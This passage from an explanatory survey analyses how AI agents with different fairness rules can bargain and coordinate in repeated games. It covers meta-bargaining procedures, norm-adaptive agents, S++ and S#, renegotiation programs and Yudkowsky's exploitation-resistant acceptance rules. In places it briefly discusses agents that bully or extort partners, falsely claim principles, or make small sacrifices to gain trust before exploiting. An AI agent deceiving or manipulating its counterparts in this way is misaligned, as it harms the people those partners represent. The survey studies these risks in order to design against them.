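Economists have designed procedures that favor different rules. Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only rule that is an equilibrium in every game. Chun's version isn't always Pareto optimal either. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) presents a modified version with better properties that still favors Kalai–Smorodinsky. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's procedure differently, and in that variant only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game.

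Trockel (2002) addressed the restriction on rules with a procedure that lets the players name any bargaining rule, works for any number of players, and still supports the Nash rule. So the Nash rule can succeed even when other rules are allowed, though its success still depends on which procedure the players use.

Averaging the two proposals rewards exaggeration. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) analyzes a step-by-step version in which each player's best choice, whatever the other does, is to propose the dictatorial rule that gives itself as much as possible. When both do this, they get the discrete Raiffa rule, which at each step gives each player half of the most it could still gain. In the money example, the firms go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.604, 0.625), and end near (0.608, 0.630). The two exaggerations roughly cancel out, but a designer who proposed a moderate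 rule out of conviction would lose out to one who exaggerated.

The table shows what the firms would get if both proposed the rule that each procedure favors.

| Procedure | Resulting rule | Money example | Running game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's or Trockel's | Nash | (0.577, 0.667) | (3, 1.5) |
| Chun's | Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.618, 0.618) | (3, 1.5) |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | (0.608, 0.630) | (3, 1.5) |
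| Naeve-Steinweg's variant of Chun's | Egalitarian | (0.618, 0.618) | (2, 2) |

In the running game, firm 2's designer would want the procedure in the last row, and firm 1's designer would want any of the others. This is their original dispute again, with the same stakes. They would disagree for the same reason about a procedure for choosing procedures. The regress ends only if something outside the dispute settles the choice at one of these levels, such as a law, an industry standard or the terms of a platform that both firms use.

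These results also assume that players name whichever rule benefits them most. A designer who proposes equality because it seems right has no reason to switch to the Nash rule after learning that a procedure rewards proposing it, and might reject the procedure instead.

Some procedures are designed to reach a compromise that neither side proposed. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) describes a procedure called Unanimous-Concession, which produces the Nash outcome when the two sides hold egalitarian criteria that are mirror images of each other. In *Compromise by “multimatum”* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), two players take turns proposing sets of options from which the other must choose. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a particular efficient compromise. That compromise depends on a common numerical scale for both players'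 preferences, so the designers would first have to agree on the scale.

### Drawing lots

Two designers who each find the other's rule reasonable might toss a coin to choose between the two rules. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, asked whether this wastes value when players of an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma prefer different bargaining rules. They proved that a lottery between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes is efficient in any Prisoner's Dilemma, even though averaging two efficient outcomes usually gives an inefficient one because the efficient frontier bulges outwards between them.

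The two rules can choose different targets when the game is asymmetric. Suppose mutual cooperation gives the players (4, 2) and mutual defection gives them (0, 0). If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 if it is player 1 and 4 if it is player 2, and the cooperator gets −1. The Nash target is then (4, 2), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky target is (3.07, 2.37), which requires player 2 to defect some of the time. If a fair coin decides which target both players use, their average payoffs are (3.54, 2.19), and no other outcome is better for both.

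This works because the frontier of a Prisoner's Dilemma consists of at most two straight stretches that meet at mutual cooperation, and both targets always lie on the same stretch. If each player's gain is measured as a fraction of its maximum, the frontier runs from (0,1) to (1,0). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction, which is at least one half. Suppose this point lies on the upper stretch, where player 2 does better than at mutual cooperation. Player 1 then gets at least half of its maximum everywhere on the lower stretch. Moving up the lower stretch towards mutual cooperation increases the product of the gains as long as player 1 has more than half. The Nash point maximizes this product, so it must lie on the upper stretch with the Kalai–Smorodinsky point, possibly at mutual cooperation itself. The same argument works with the players swapped.

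A lottery wastes value when the frontier bends between the two targets. In the three-action game, player 2's designer gave its own side more weight and aimed for (2.25, 3.5). If player 1's designer did the same and aimed for (3.5, 2.25), a coin toss between the two targets would give each player 2.875 on average, less than the 3 each would get by cooperating every round. In the money example, where the frontier curves, a coin toss between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes costs firm 2 only about 0.0004, because the two points are close together.

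The running game's frontier is a single straight line, so a lottery between any two targets on it is efficient. A coin toss between (3, 1.5) and (2, 2) gives the firms (2.5, 1.75) on average. The loser has no reason to abandon the agreement after the toss, since each target is an equilibrium once both agents follow the same path to it.

But both agents have to use the same coin. If each tosses its own, they choose different targets half the time. The designers could use a public number that neither controls, such as the last digit of a published exchange rate, provided they agree on which target an odd or even digit selects. They also have to agree on the odds and on which targets go into the draw. For example, Firm 1's designer would do better to enter (4, 1) than (3, 1.5), because the average would then be (3, 1.5) instead of (2.5, 1.75).

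### Letting the cost of enforcement decide

Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, suggests choosing the division that a society can sustain as a social norm at the lowest cost, which avoids having to compare axioms. In Tatur's example, two people make a good worth $1, but either can steal it before it is finished and sell it for $0.60. A norm specifies how to divide the dollar and the penalty for stealing. Under an equal split, a penalty of $0.10 is enough to deter either person. Under a 70/30 split, deterring the person with the smaller share takes a penalty of $0.30. If harsher penalties cost society more, the equal split is the cheapest to sustain.

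Other sanctions lead to other rules. Tatur obtains the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when anyone who tries to take more than their share has a fixed chance of being left with nothing. The most tempting deviation is then to try to take everything, so the player who gets the smallest fraction of its maximum needs the strongest deterrent. If that chance instead rises in proportion to the extra amount the player tries to take, the Nash rule selects the division that needs the weakest deterrent.

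The next table shows the weakest of these sanctions that keeps two firms honest when they have to split a dollar. Firm 1 values money at its square root, and firm 2 values it at face value.

| Type of sanction | Equal split | Kalai–Smorodinsky: 38% to firm 1 | Nash: 33% to firm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed cost, when a thief can get $0.60 | $0.10 | $0.22 | $0.27 |
| A fixed chance of getting nothing | 50% | 38% | 42% |
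| A chance of getting nothing that rises with each extra cent taken | 2.0 points per cent | 1.6 points per cent | 1.5 points per cent |

A different division is cheapest under each type of sanction. Two designers who planned to use the same type could in principle derive a shared target from it, but firm 1 would prefer the sanction with the fixed cost and firm 2 the one with the rising chance.

This approach also can't be used to choose a target in the running game. An agent there never gains by departing alone from a shared path along the frontier, even without a sanction, so every division on the frontier is equally easy to sustain.

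## Agents that can switch between fairness rules

Designers who can't agree on a rule, a procedure or a coin toss can still leave the choice to their agents. An agent with several acceptable rules can switch when its partner follows a different one. The agents with a single rule could not switch, so they either kept failing to coordinate or punished a partner that was also following a fairness rule.

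### Redrawing a rule

As Stastny and colleagues define it, an agent that follows a single norm complies until its test detects a deviation, then punishes. A norm-adaptive agent has several norms and chooses among them based on the history of play. It must have a possible history for each norm that would lead it to choose that norm.

Their own example, amTFT(W), extends the tit-for-tat algorithm amTFT(w) by replacing the single welfare function w with a set W. The agent starts with a function from W, chosen at random or by preference. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the partner is merely following a different welfare function. If so, the agent redraws its own function from W. It punishes only if it detects defection that a different function doesn't explain.

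In the running game, suppose both agents hold the utilitarian rule, which requires B, and the inequity-averse rule, which requires S. Each starts with the rule that favors its own firm, so they mismatch in week 1. Each recognizes the other's rule and picks again between the two with equal probability, so their new picks match half the time. On average they lose week 1 and one more week. Over a 52-week year the firms can expect about 150 and 75, compared with 68 and 34 if both agents had punished permanently.

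The draws have to be random. If each agent switched to its partner's rule after every mismatch, the two agents would swap demands each week and never match.

An agent can also favor one rule when it redraws. The table assumes that the agents draw from the first week on and that one week is enough to recognize a rule.

| Firm 1's agent draws the utilitarian rule | Firm 2's agent draws the utilitarian rule | Chance that a draw matches | Average weeks lost | Average payoffs after matching |
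|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 50% | 1 | (3, 1.5) |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 1 | (3.8, 1.1) |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 4.6 | (3, 1.5) |
| 50% | Never | 50% | 1 | (2, 2) |
| 90% | Never | 10% | 9 | (2, 2) |

Firm 1 gains a lot by favoring its own rule when its partner chooses evenly between the rules, and it does so without adding any delay. If both firms favor their own rules, neither gets a better division and they wait more than four times as long. Larger sets of rules also slow the search. If each agent holds three rules and they share only one, agents that choose evenly among their rules will both pick the shared one in one of every nine tries on average.

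Recognizing a rule may also take more than a week. If the agents also hold the Nash rule, which alternates between B and S, a single S from the partner is consistent with both alternation and equality.

In the running game, Stastny and colleagues found that coordination failed only when the two agents had no fairness rule in common. In their asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing of inflexible agents, a utilitarian player 1 with an inequity-averse player 2, had a normalized score of 0.12. The score rose to 0.69 when only player 2 held both rules, and to 0.91 when only player 1 or both players did.

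Flexibility did hurt performance there. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82, but replacing player 2 with a flexible agent lowered the score to 0.69, even though the flexible agent also held the utilitarian rule. The flexible agent may have spent time on the wrong rule or misread its partner's moves.

### Why both sides won't stay flexible

An agent that holds both rules ends up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues show the consequences with a simple protocol. Before playing, each agent announces the set of rules it is willing to follow. If the sets overlap, a shared random draw picks one rule from the overlap for both agents. If they don't, each agent falls back on a default, which is the utilitarian rule for firm 1 and the inequity-averse rule for firm 2. The payoffs in the running game are:

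| | Firm 2 announces utilitarian only | Firm 2 announces inequity-averse only | Firm 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 announces utilitarian only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Firm 1 announces inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Firm 1 announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both firms announce both rules, they always coordinate and receive average payoffs of (3, 1.5). But firm 1 could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian rule, and firm 2 could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by announcing only the inequity-averse one, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for one firm to announce only the rule it prefers and the other to announce both, because the flexible firm could only lose by insisting on its own preferred rule.

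The November paper states that replacing a one-rule agent with a flexible agent that also holds that rule leaves neither player worse off. This is true if the partner is inflexible, but with a flexible partner, the replacement would reduce firm 1's payoff from 4 to 3.

In pure coordination, where neither player cares which option they match on, announcing every option never does worse than announcing one. Flexibility can be a disadvantage only when the players prefer different options.

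Even so, being able to accept either rule helps designers who can't predict each other. Neither firm has a reason to announce only the rule that favors the other, since announcing both never does worse. Each firm therefore either insists on its favorite or accepts both. This is a game of chicken, where each firm does best to insist if the other gives way, but both do worst if both insist. In the equilibrium where they randomize, each firm insists a third of the time, so they clash about 11% of the time and their average payoffs are (2.67, 1.33). If each had to commit to a single rule, they would clash about 56% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and their average payoffs would be half as large.

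Making a clash more costly also helps when agents are flexible. If a clash cost each firm 3 a week, firm 1 would insist one time in nine and firm 2 one time in six, so they would clash less than 2% of the time. When designers could choose only between two fixed targets, the chance of a clash stayed above one half however costly it was, because conceding was also risky. A flexible agent avoids that risk because it concedes only if its partner insists.

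Stastny and colleagues show more generally that better engineering can't remove the tradeoff. Suppose firm 1's agent is half of an equilibrium that pays (4,1), and firm 2's agent is half of one that pays (2,2). By the definition of equilibrium, firm 1 can't earn more than 2 against firm 2's agent, whichever agent it deploys, and firm 2 can't earn more than 1 against firm 1's agent. When these two agents meet, the firms therefore get at most (2,1), even if the agents can communicate. If firm 2's agent were accommodating enough to let firm 1 earn 3, firm 1 would exploit it instead of settling for 2.

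Stastny and colleagues state this limit for any two rules, but the argument works only when each agent follows the rule that favors its own firm. If firm 1's agent is egalitarian and firm 2's is utilitarian, the argument limits the firms to 4 and 2, which rules out no point on the frontier.

### Lowering expectations instead of changing principles

An agent can also switch targets without evaluating their fairness. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes a method that computes many strategies from a game's payoffs and gradually lowers the payoff it requires until one of the strategies meets it. The best-known version of this method is S++.

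S++ first lists possible targets. Each must be a single joint action or a cycle of two joint actions, must give both players more than their security values, and must be enforceable by punishment. In the running game, three qualify: (B,B), (S,S) and alternation between them. For each target, S++ builds a leader strategy, which plays its part of the target and punishes a partner that has gained by deviating, and a follower strategy, which plays its part without threats. It also has a strategy that responds to the partner's past behavior and one that guarantees the security value.

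Each strategy has a potential, which is the payoff S++ could reasonably expect from it. The agent also has an aspiration level, which begins at the highest potential, and it considers only strategies whose potential meets that level. After following a strategy for τ rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates its aspiration α:

new α = λ^τ × old α + (1 − λ^τ) × R

With λ at 0.99, as in Crandall's experiments, the aspiration moves 1% of the way towards the latest payoff each round.

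If both firms deploy S++, firm 1's agent starts with an aspiration of 4 and insists on B, while firm 2's starts at 2 and insists on S. They earn nothing, so both aspirations fall by 1% a week. After 29 weeks the aspirations have fallen by a quarter, to 3 and 1.5, and both agents begin to consider alternation. They do so at the same time because alternation gives each firm the same fraction of its best payoff, which is also why the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects it. They may still need several attempts, since either agent can go back to insisting and they can alternate out of step. After a mismatch, the follower strategies restart at a random point in the cycle, which can bring them into step.

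Against a partner that always plays S, firm 1's agent would insist on B for 29 weeks and earn nothing. It could then also try alternation, which would match the partner's choice every second week and average 1, still below its aspiration. It wouldn't settle for S every week until its aspiration fell to 2, which would take at least 69 weeks in all. An agent that redraws evenly between two rules would lose only about one week. But conceding slowly gives the partner less reason to insist on S. If the firms' arrangement lasted only a year, a partner that insisted on S against this agent would earn nothing for the first 29 weeks and at most 46 over the remaining 23 weeks, compared with 52 if it played B from the start.

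Crandall added the method to four existing algorithms and tested them in ten games, including a version of Battle of the Sexes, against twelve other algorithms. Four of these opponents were fixed strategies, four were reinforcement learners, and four chose among strategies as S++ does. Crandall measured disappointment, which is how much less an algorithm earned than its best single strategy would have earned if used from the start. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. After 1,000 rounds, all four algorithms had an average disappointment below 0.05, much lower than without the method.

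The method was sometimes slow against Bully, a fixed strategy that insists on a one-sided deal. In the first 100 rounds, one of the four algorithms did worse against Bully with the falling aspiration than without it, because its aspiration took a long time to fall to the modest payoff that Bully allowed.

In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms across the 144 types of game with two players and two actions. They ranked the algorithms on six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and S++ came first or second every time. In Chicken, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself, then switched to fair cooperation when that failed. Against the Bully algorithm, it learned to accept the smaller share.

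Insisting can work well when partners adapt. In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff. But it ranked 20th of 25 algorithms by worst result, so designers who copied it would be relying on their partners to give way.

S++ didn't cooperate reliably with people, so Crandall and colleagues enabled it to send and respond to simple messages, and called the result S#. It can propose a plan, threaten punishment or announce forgiveness. When its partner proposes a plan, S# considers the strategies that fit the plan and meet its own aspiration level. In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both among people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# agents cooperated more consistently than pairs that included a person.

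Messages could help two agents in the running game alternate in step. They wouldn't necessarily shorten the standoff, because S# would ignore a proposal to alternate until its aspiration had fallen to 3. Crandall and colleagues defined cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, so their results measure how often agents reached that one target. The results show that adaptable agents can cooperate with many kinds of partner, but the experiments didn't pair agents whose designers had chosen rival fairness rules.

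*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes the strategies that S# can try in a game about sharing blocks. They range from always taking the best blocks, through taking turns, to letting the partner have the best blocks, and each is combined with a threat of punishment. S# chooses among these strategies by how much they earn, so it may bully a partner that accepts being bullied.

### Working out what the partner will accept

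A flexible agent has to find out which rules its partner will accept, and a mistake can be permanent. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which a player must guess which of two conventions its partner follows. If the player guesses right, it gets a payoff of 2 each round. If its first move is wrong, the partner switches permanently to a safe action, and the player gets only 1 each round. No strategy gets 2 with both kinds of partner. The best expected payoff a player can guarantee is 1.5 per round, which it gets by choosing a convention with a coin toss at the start.

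Enforcers with permanent punishment create the same problem in the running game. Suppose firm 1's agent is flexible and thinks firm 2's agent is equally likely to enforce (4,1) or (2,2). If it opens with B, it gets 4 or is held to 4/3, for an average of 2.67. Opening with S averages 1.67. A flexible agent for firm 2 in the same position does better by opening with S. Each should therefore open with its own favorite, and its flexibility doesn't help if that first guess is wrong.

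An agent can also misread a forgiving partner. Suppose firm 2's agent plays B only if firm 1's agent has played B in more than two thirds of all past weeks. If firm 1's agent played S for the first ten weeks, it would then have to play B for more than 20 weeks before its partner followed. If it gave up after 15, it would wrongly conclude that its partner refused to play B.

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that this kind of problem has no general solution. They considered partners that always forgive, meaning that a learner who commits to an option eventually gets the same average payoff whatever happened before. Even so, in some games with three or more actions, every learning algorithm does worse against some forgiving partner than the best fixed choice would. The partner can keep increasing how long the learner must commit before the partner's behavior settles, so the learner never finds out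 what an option is worth. The shortfall they prove is at most 1/18 of the payoff range with three actions and approaches one half as the number of actions grows. The theorem doesn't cover games with two actions, such as the running game.

Newer learning agents infer a partner's strategy from play without a list of rules. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with a randomly generated simple strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to identify their partner within a game and adapt to it, and pairs of learners came to cooperate. Agents that were told whom they were playing, or that trained only with other learners, ended up defecting.

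Weis and colleagues base their explanation on the same weakness that Stastny and colleagues found in flexible agents. They froze an adaptive agent and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Mutual exploitation had a good outcome here, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate. In the running game, firm 1's agent would push towards (B,B) and firm 2's towards (S,S), and the experiment doesn't show what the outcome would be.

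Inferring a fairness rule is also harder than inferring a strategy, because the same moves can follow from different rules, or from the same rule applied to different beliefs about the payoffs. Stastny and colleagues note that amTFT(W) relies on a short list of welfare functions that its designer supplies, and that disagreements about beliefs need other methods. They suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use, such as the axioms that distinguish the Nash rule from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

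### Sincere rules and convenient ones

Agents that can switch fairness rules give the designers of other agents a reason to include only the rule that favors their own side. A flexible agent could counter this by giving way only to partners that hold their rule sincerely, if it could tell which ones do.

Stastny and colleagues would exclude demands that no impartial welfare function supports. In the running game, this rule excludes no efficient demand, because each point from (2,2) to (4,1) has some impartial function that supports it. For example, a firm that wanted about 3.5 could propose maximizing the sum of the cube roots of the payoffs, which selects (3.51, 1.24). This function treats the firms identically, but a designer could have chosen it solely for its result.

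As a different safeguard, S# gives less weight to a partner's proposals if the partner repeatedly fails to carry them out. This catches a partner that promises to cooperate and then defects, but it would not catch an agent that openly demands (4,1) and always plays B.

Better evidence comes from games in which the rule works against the agent that invokes it. A sincere utilitarian would accept the smaller share whenever that raised the total, while an opportunist would switch to equality. Suppose sincere and opportunistic partners are equally common, and a sincere partner's rule favors it in half of all games. If a partner's rule favors it in three games in a row, the chance that it is an opportunist rises from 50% to 89%. A single choice against its own interest would show that a partner doesn't always pick the convenient rule, but a cleverer opportunist could make a small sacrifice to gain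 trust before a large deal. The two firms' agents can't collect this evidence from their weekly game, because their positions never change.

Agents that explain themselves in words could also describe their principles, but this creates more room for deception. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model agents make value-based commitments to each other. It also raises the open question of how to prevent manipulation by agents that falsely claim to be principled.

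Sincerity may be the wrong test for whether an agent should accept the other side's rule. The experiments on self-serving bias suggest that a designer can honestly come to believe in the rule that benefits their own firm, so an agent that accepted every honestly held rule would still reward that bias. Designers could instead make one-sided demands less profitable, whatever the motive, by having their agents accept such demands only with a penalty for the side that makes them.

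## Settling for a smaller deal: priced concessions and renegotiation

Agents can avoid both giving in to an unfair demand and fighting over it by settling for a deal that wastes part of the gains from cooperation but still leaves both better off than fighting. One agent can accept an unfair deal on terms that reduce what the other side gains by demanding it. Alternatively, both can keep their demands and, if these clash, settle for such a deal instead of fighting.

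### Accepting an unfair deal at a price

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two agents play four rounds and know each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. Their total payoffs are (8,8) if both always defect and (12,12) if both always cooperate.

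The second agent might demand that the first cooperate in all four rounds while the second defects in one, which gives (9,14). Accepting would give the first agent 1 more than the fallback of (8,8). Yudkowsky argues that the first agent should refuse, because agents that could predict its acceptance would never offer it anything better.

The first agent's choice is harder if the second sincerely believes that (11,13) is fair. (The figures are only illustrative, since the second agent can get at most 12.67 in this game if the first gets 11.) Accepting (11,13) would give other agents a reason to adjust their ideas of fairness in their own favor, while refusing would leave both with 8. Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent could accept something like (10,11). The second agent then gets 11, less than the 12 it would get under the first agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by holding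 a different view. The second agent can accept for the same reason, since the first gets 10, less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

As a general rule, an agent should accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. The agent can prepare a list of such deals, each worse for both sides than the one before. Yudkowsky's example begins with (100,100), (98,99) and (96,98). If the deals become too lopsided, the list should end well before it reaches the no-deal payoffs. Two agents with such lists look for a deal that both can accept.

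In the running game, suppose again that firm 1's agent considers (3, 1.5) fair and firm 2's agent considers (2, 2) fair. Firm 2's agent can accept deals that give firm 1 less than 2, and firm 1's agent can accept deals that give firm 2 less than 1.5. The deal (1.9, 1.4) meets both conditions, and both firms prefer it to the (4/3, 2/3) they get from mutual attack. To achieve it, the agents would have to mismatch on purpose in about 22% of weeks.

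### Accepting only some of the time

An agent can also penalize a demand by randomly refusing it some of the time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed accepting (11,13) with 80% probability and otherwise defecting. The agent making the demand then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the deal it rejected. The accepting agent expects 10.4.

The highest probability that avoids rewarding a demand is

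(f − d) ÷ (x − d)

where x is what the other side demands for itself, f is what it would get from the deal the responding agent considers fair, and d is what it gets after a refusal. At any lower probability, the other side loses by making the demand. If refusal leads to permanent mutual attack in the running game, the limits are:

| Responding agent | Deal it considers fair | Deal the other side demands | Accept less than | Average payoffs at the limit |
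|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2's | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | 40% of the time | (2, 1) |
| Firm 2's | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | 25% | (2, 0.75) |
| Firm 1's | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) | 62.5% | (1.75, 1.5) |

When the firms demand (3, 1.5) and (2, 2), their average payoffs are just under (1.88, 1.25) if both agents follow this policy and a public coin flip decides which one must respond.

The refusal has to be final. If firm 1's agent could repeat its demand once after a refusal, its chance of success would rise from 40% to 64% and firm 1 would expect 2.4, more than the 2 it gets from the deal firm 2 considers fair. Yudkowsky similarly warns that selling a buyer only half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no deterrent if the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

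Firm 2's agent must also go through with a refusal even though firm 2 would get 1.5 from the deal and only 2/3 from the fight. And firm 1 can't tell from a single refusal whether the agent accepts 39% of the time or never. A published rule and a public random draw would solve this second problem.

Partners that accept everything make the price harder to set because, as a comment in the same discussion points out, a few of them can make it worthwhile to demand more from everyone. If one in ten of firm 1's possible partners accepted (3, 1.5) outright, the others would have to accept it less than a third of the time to keep the demand unprofitable. If more than four in ten accepted it outright, the demand would be profitable even if all the others refused.

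### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler solution in which each side receives what the other thinks it deserves. Firm 2's agent thinks firm 1 deserves 2, and firm 1's agent thinks firm 2 deserves 1.5, so the result is (2, 1.5). The firms can reach it with a six-week cycle of one week of (B,B), four of (S,S) and one deliberate mismatch. Any deal that is better for both firms would give at least one of them more than the other considers fair.

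Under this rule, an agent's view of fairness affects only the other side's payoff, so the agent loses nothing by being harsh. If firm 1's agent instead declares (4, 1) fair, firm 2's payoff drops from 1.5 to 1, while firm 1 still gets 2. One commenter called agents "pirates" if they choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way. Even an agent that isn't spiteful could threaten to become harsher unless its partner made concessions.

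Yudkowsky's version avoids this by including a penalty. For each unit that firm 2 falls short of its fair payoff of 2, its agent can require firm 1 to get k less than 2. Firm 1's agent can apply the same penalty to firm 2. The agents then accept only deals for which

u1 ≤ 2 − k(2 − u2) and u2 ≤ 1.5 − k(3 − u1).

The best deal that satisfies both conditions depends on k:

| Penalty k | Payoffs |
|---|---|
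| 0 (Armstrong's rule) | (2, 1.5) |
| 0.1 | (1.94, 1.39) |
| 0.25 | (1.8, 1.2) |
| 0.5 | (1.33, 0.67) |

With a penalty of 0.1, declaring (4, 1) fair would lower firm 1's payoff from 1.94 to 1.88 and firm 2's from 1.39 to 0.79. A small penalty therefore deters an agent that cares only about its own payoff, but not one that will accept a small loss to hurt its partner. With a penalty of 0.5, the firms do no better than under mutual attack.

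Commenters disagreed about whether agents need a penalty. Some argued that agents could reduce it almost to zero if they could read each other's code and were known to refuse blackmail. Others would keep it because nothing else stops a partner from being harsh on a whim.

Another commenter suggested giving the wasted value to a third party. If payoffs are money, the firms could alternate between (B,B) and (S,S) to earn (3, 1.5), and firm 1 could give 1 a week to an outsider. The firms would still end up with (2, 1.5), but nothing would go to waste. The idea fails if the outsider secretly returns the money to firm 1, or if everyone who could receive it is already part of the deal.

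### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure for any number of players. Each player chooses a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each of its actions, and these strategies together make up an outcome. Each player also has a fair set, the set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

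This works only if the fair sets overlap, so the post places conditions on them. Each player must have at least one response that it considers fair, whatever the other players do. Any mixture of two fair responses must be fair, and so must the limit of any sequence of fair outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which every player's strategy is a fair response to the others.

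The post's second example shows that small differences can leave both players worse off. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so each gets 1 if both always cooperate. Each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1, an extra 0.1, and the other 0.8. For every unit a player gets below 1.1, it requires the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. The best outcome that both consider fair gives each about 0.77, which is 0.23 less than if both always cooperated.

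A poorly chosen fair set gives no protection. In another example, one player considers any outcome fair if it cooperates. The procedure could then select an outcome in which that player always cooperates and the other always defects, giving the cooperator −1 and the defector 2.

The procedure also requires players to know each other's mixed strategies while choosing their own. In the post, this knowledge would come from something like a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. The procedure can't select (3, 1.5) for a single week of the running game, because the players randomize independently and that target requires a shared coin or an agreed alternation.

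### Keeping the demands and replacing the fight

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) considered players who send representatives to play on their behalf and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the players could change the representatives' instructions to guarantee each player at least as much as before. Such a change is called a safe Pareto improvement.

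*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over a territory. They could instead tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither has to lower its demands or agree on what would be fair, and both avoid the damage fighting would cause.

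DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when players who do have beliefs about each other would each choose such an improvement on their own. They used program games, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. This allows new kinds of cooperation. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

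Reading code does not settle a bargaining problem, however. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' Scheduling Game, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting between the people they represent:

| | Assistant 2 picks slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1 picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant 1 picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
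| **Assistant 1 picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A flexible program might demand its owner's favorite slot but give way if the other program always insists on a different one. If each person thinks the other will probably submit a flexible program, each does best to submit one that always insists. Both programs then insist on different slots, and no meeting takes place. These choices form a subjective equilibrium, meaning each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

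### The renegotiation program

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is to wrap each player's original program, called the default, in a renegotiation program. It also contains a renegotiation function, which maps outcomes to ones that are at least as good for both players. The program runs as follows:

- Line 1 checks whether the other player's program is also a renegotiation program.
- If it is, line 2 works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
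- Line 3 checks whether both renegotiation functions replace that outcome with the same alternative.
- If they do, line 4 plays this player's part of the alternative.
- If they don't, lines 5 and 6 play this player's part of the original outcome.
- If the other program is not a renegotiation program, lines 7 and 8 run the default program against it.

In the Scheduling Game, one default program picks slot 1 and the other picks slot 2, so each person gets nothing. If both renegotiation functions replace every mismatch with slot 3, both programs pick slot 3 and each person gets 1. Each default program still picks its person's favorite slot, and against a program without a renegotiation function, each program would behave as before.

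DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a player never expects to lose by wrapping its program in this way, as long as it is certain that others won't punish it. Not punishing it means that if the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other program responds to the wrapped program just as it would to the default inside. The wrapper then either makes no difference or improves the outcome.

The functions must still return the same alternative, so the players face a second bargaining problem over which alternative to use. If one function replaces a mismatch with slot 3 and the other replaces it with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, the programs go back to the mismatch.

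### The Pareto meet minimum

To reduce this problem, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable alternatives. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the programs play their default outcome.

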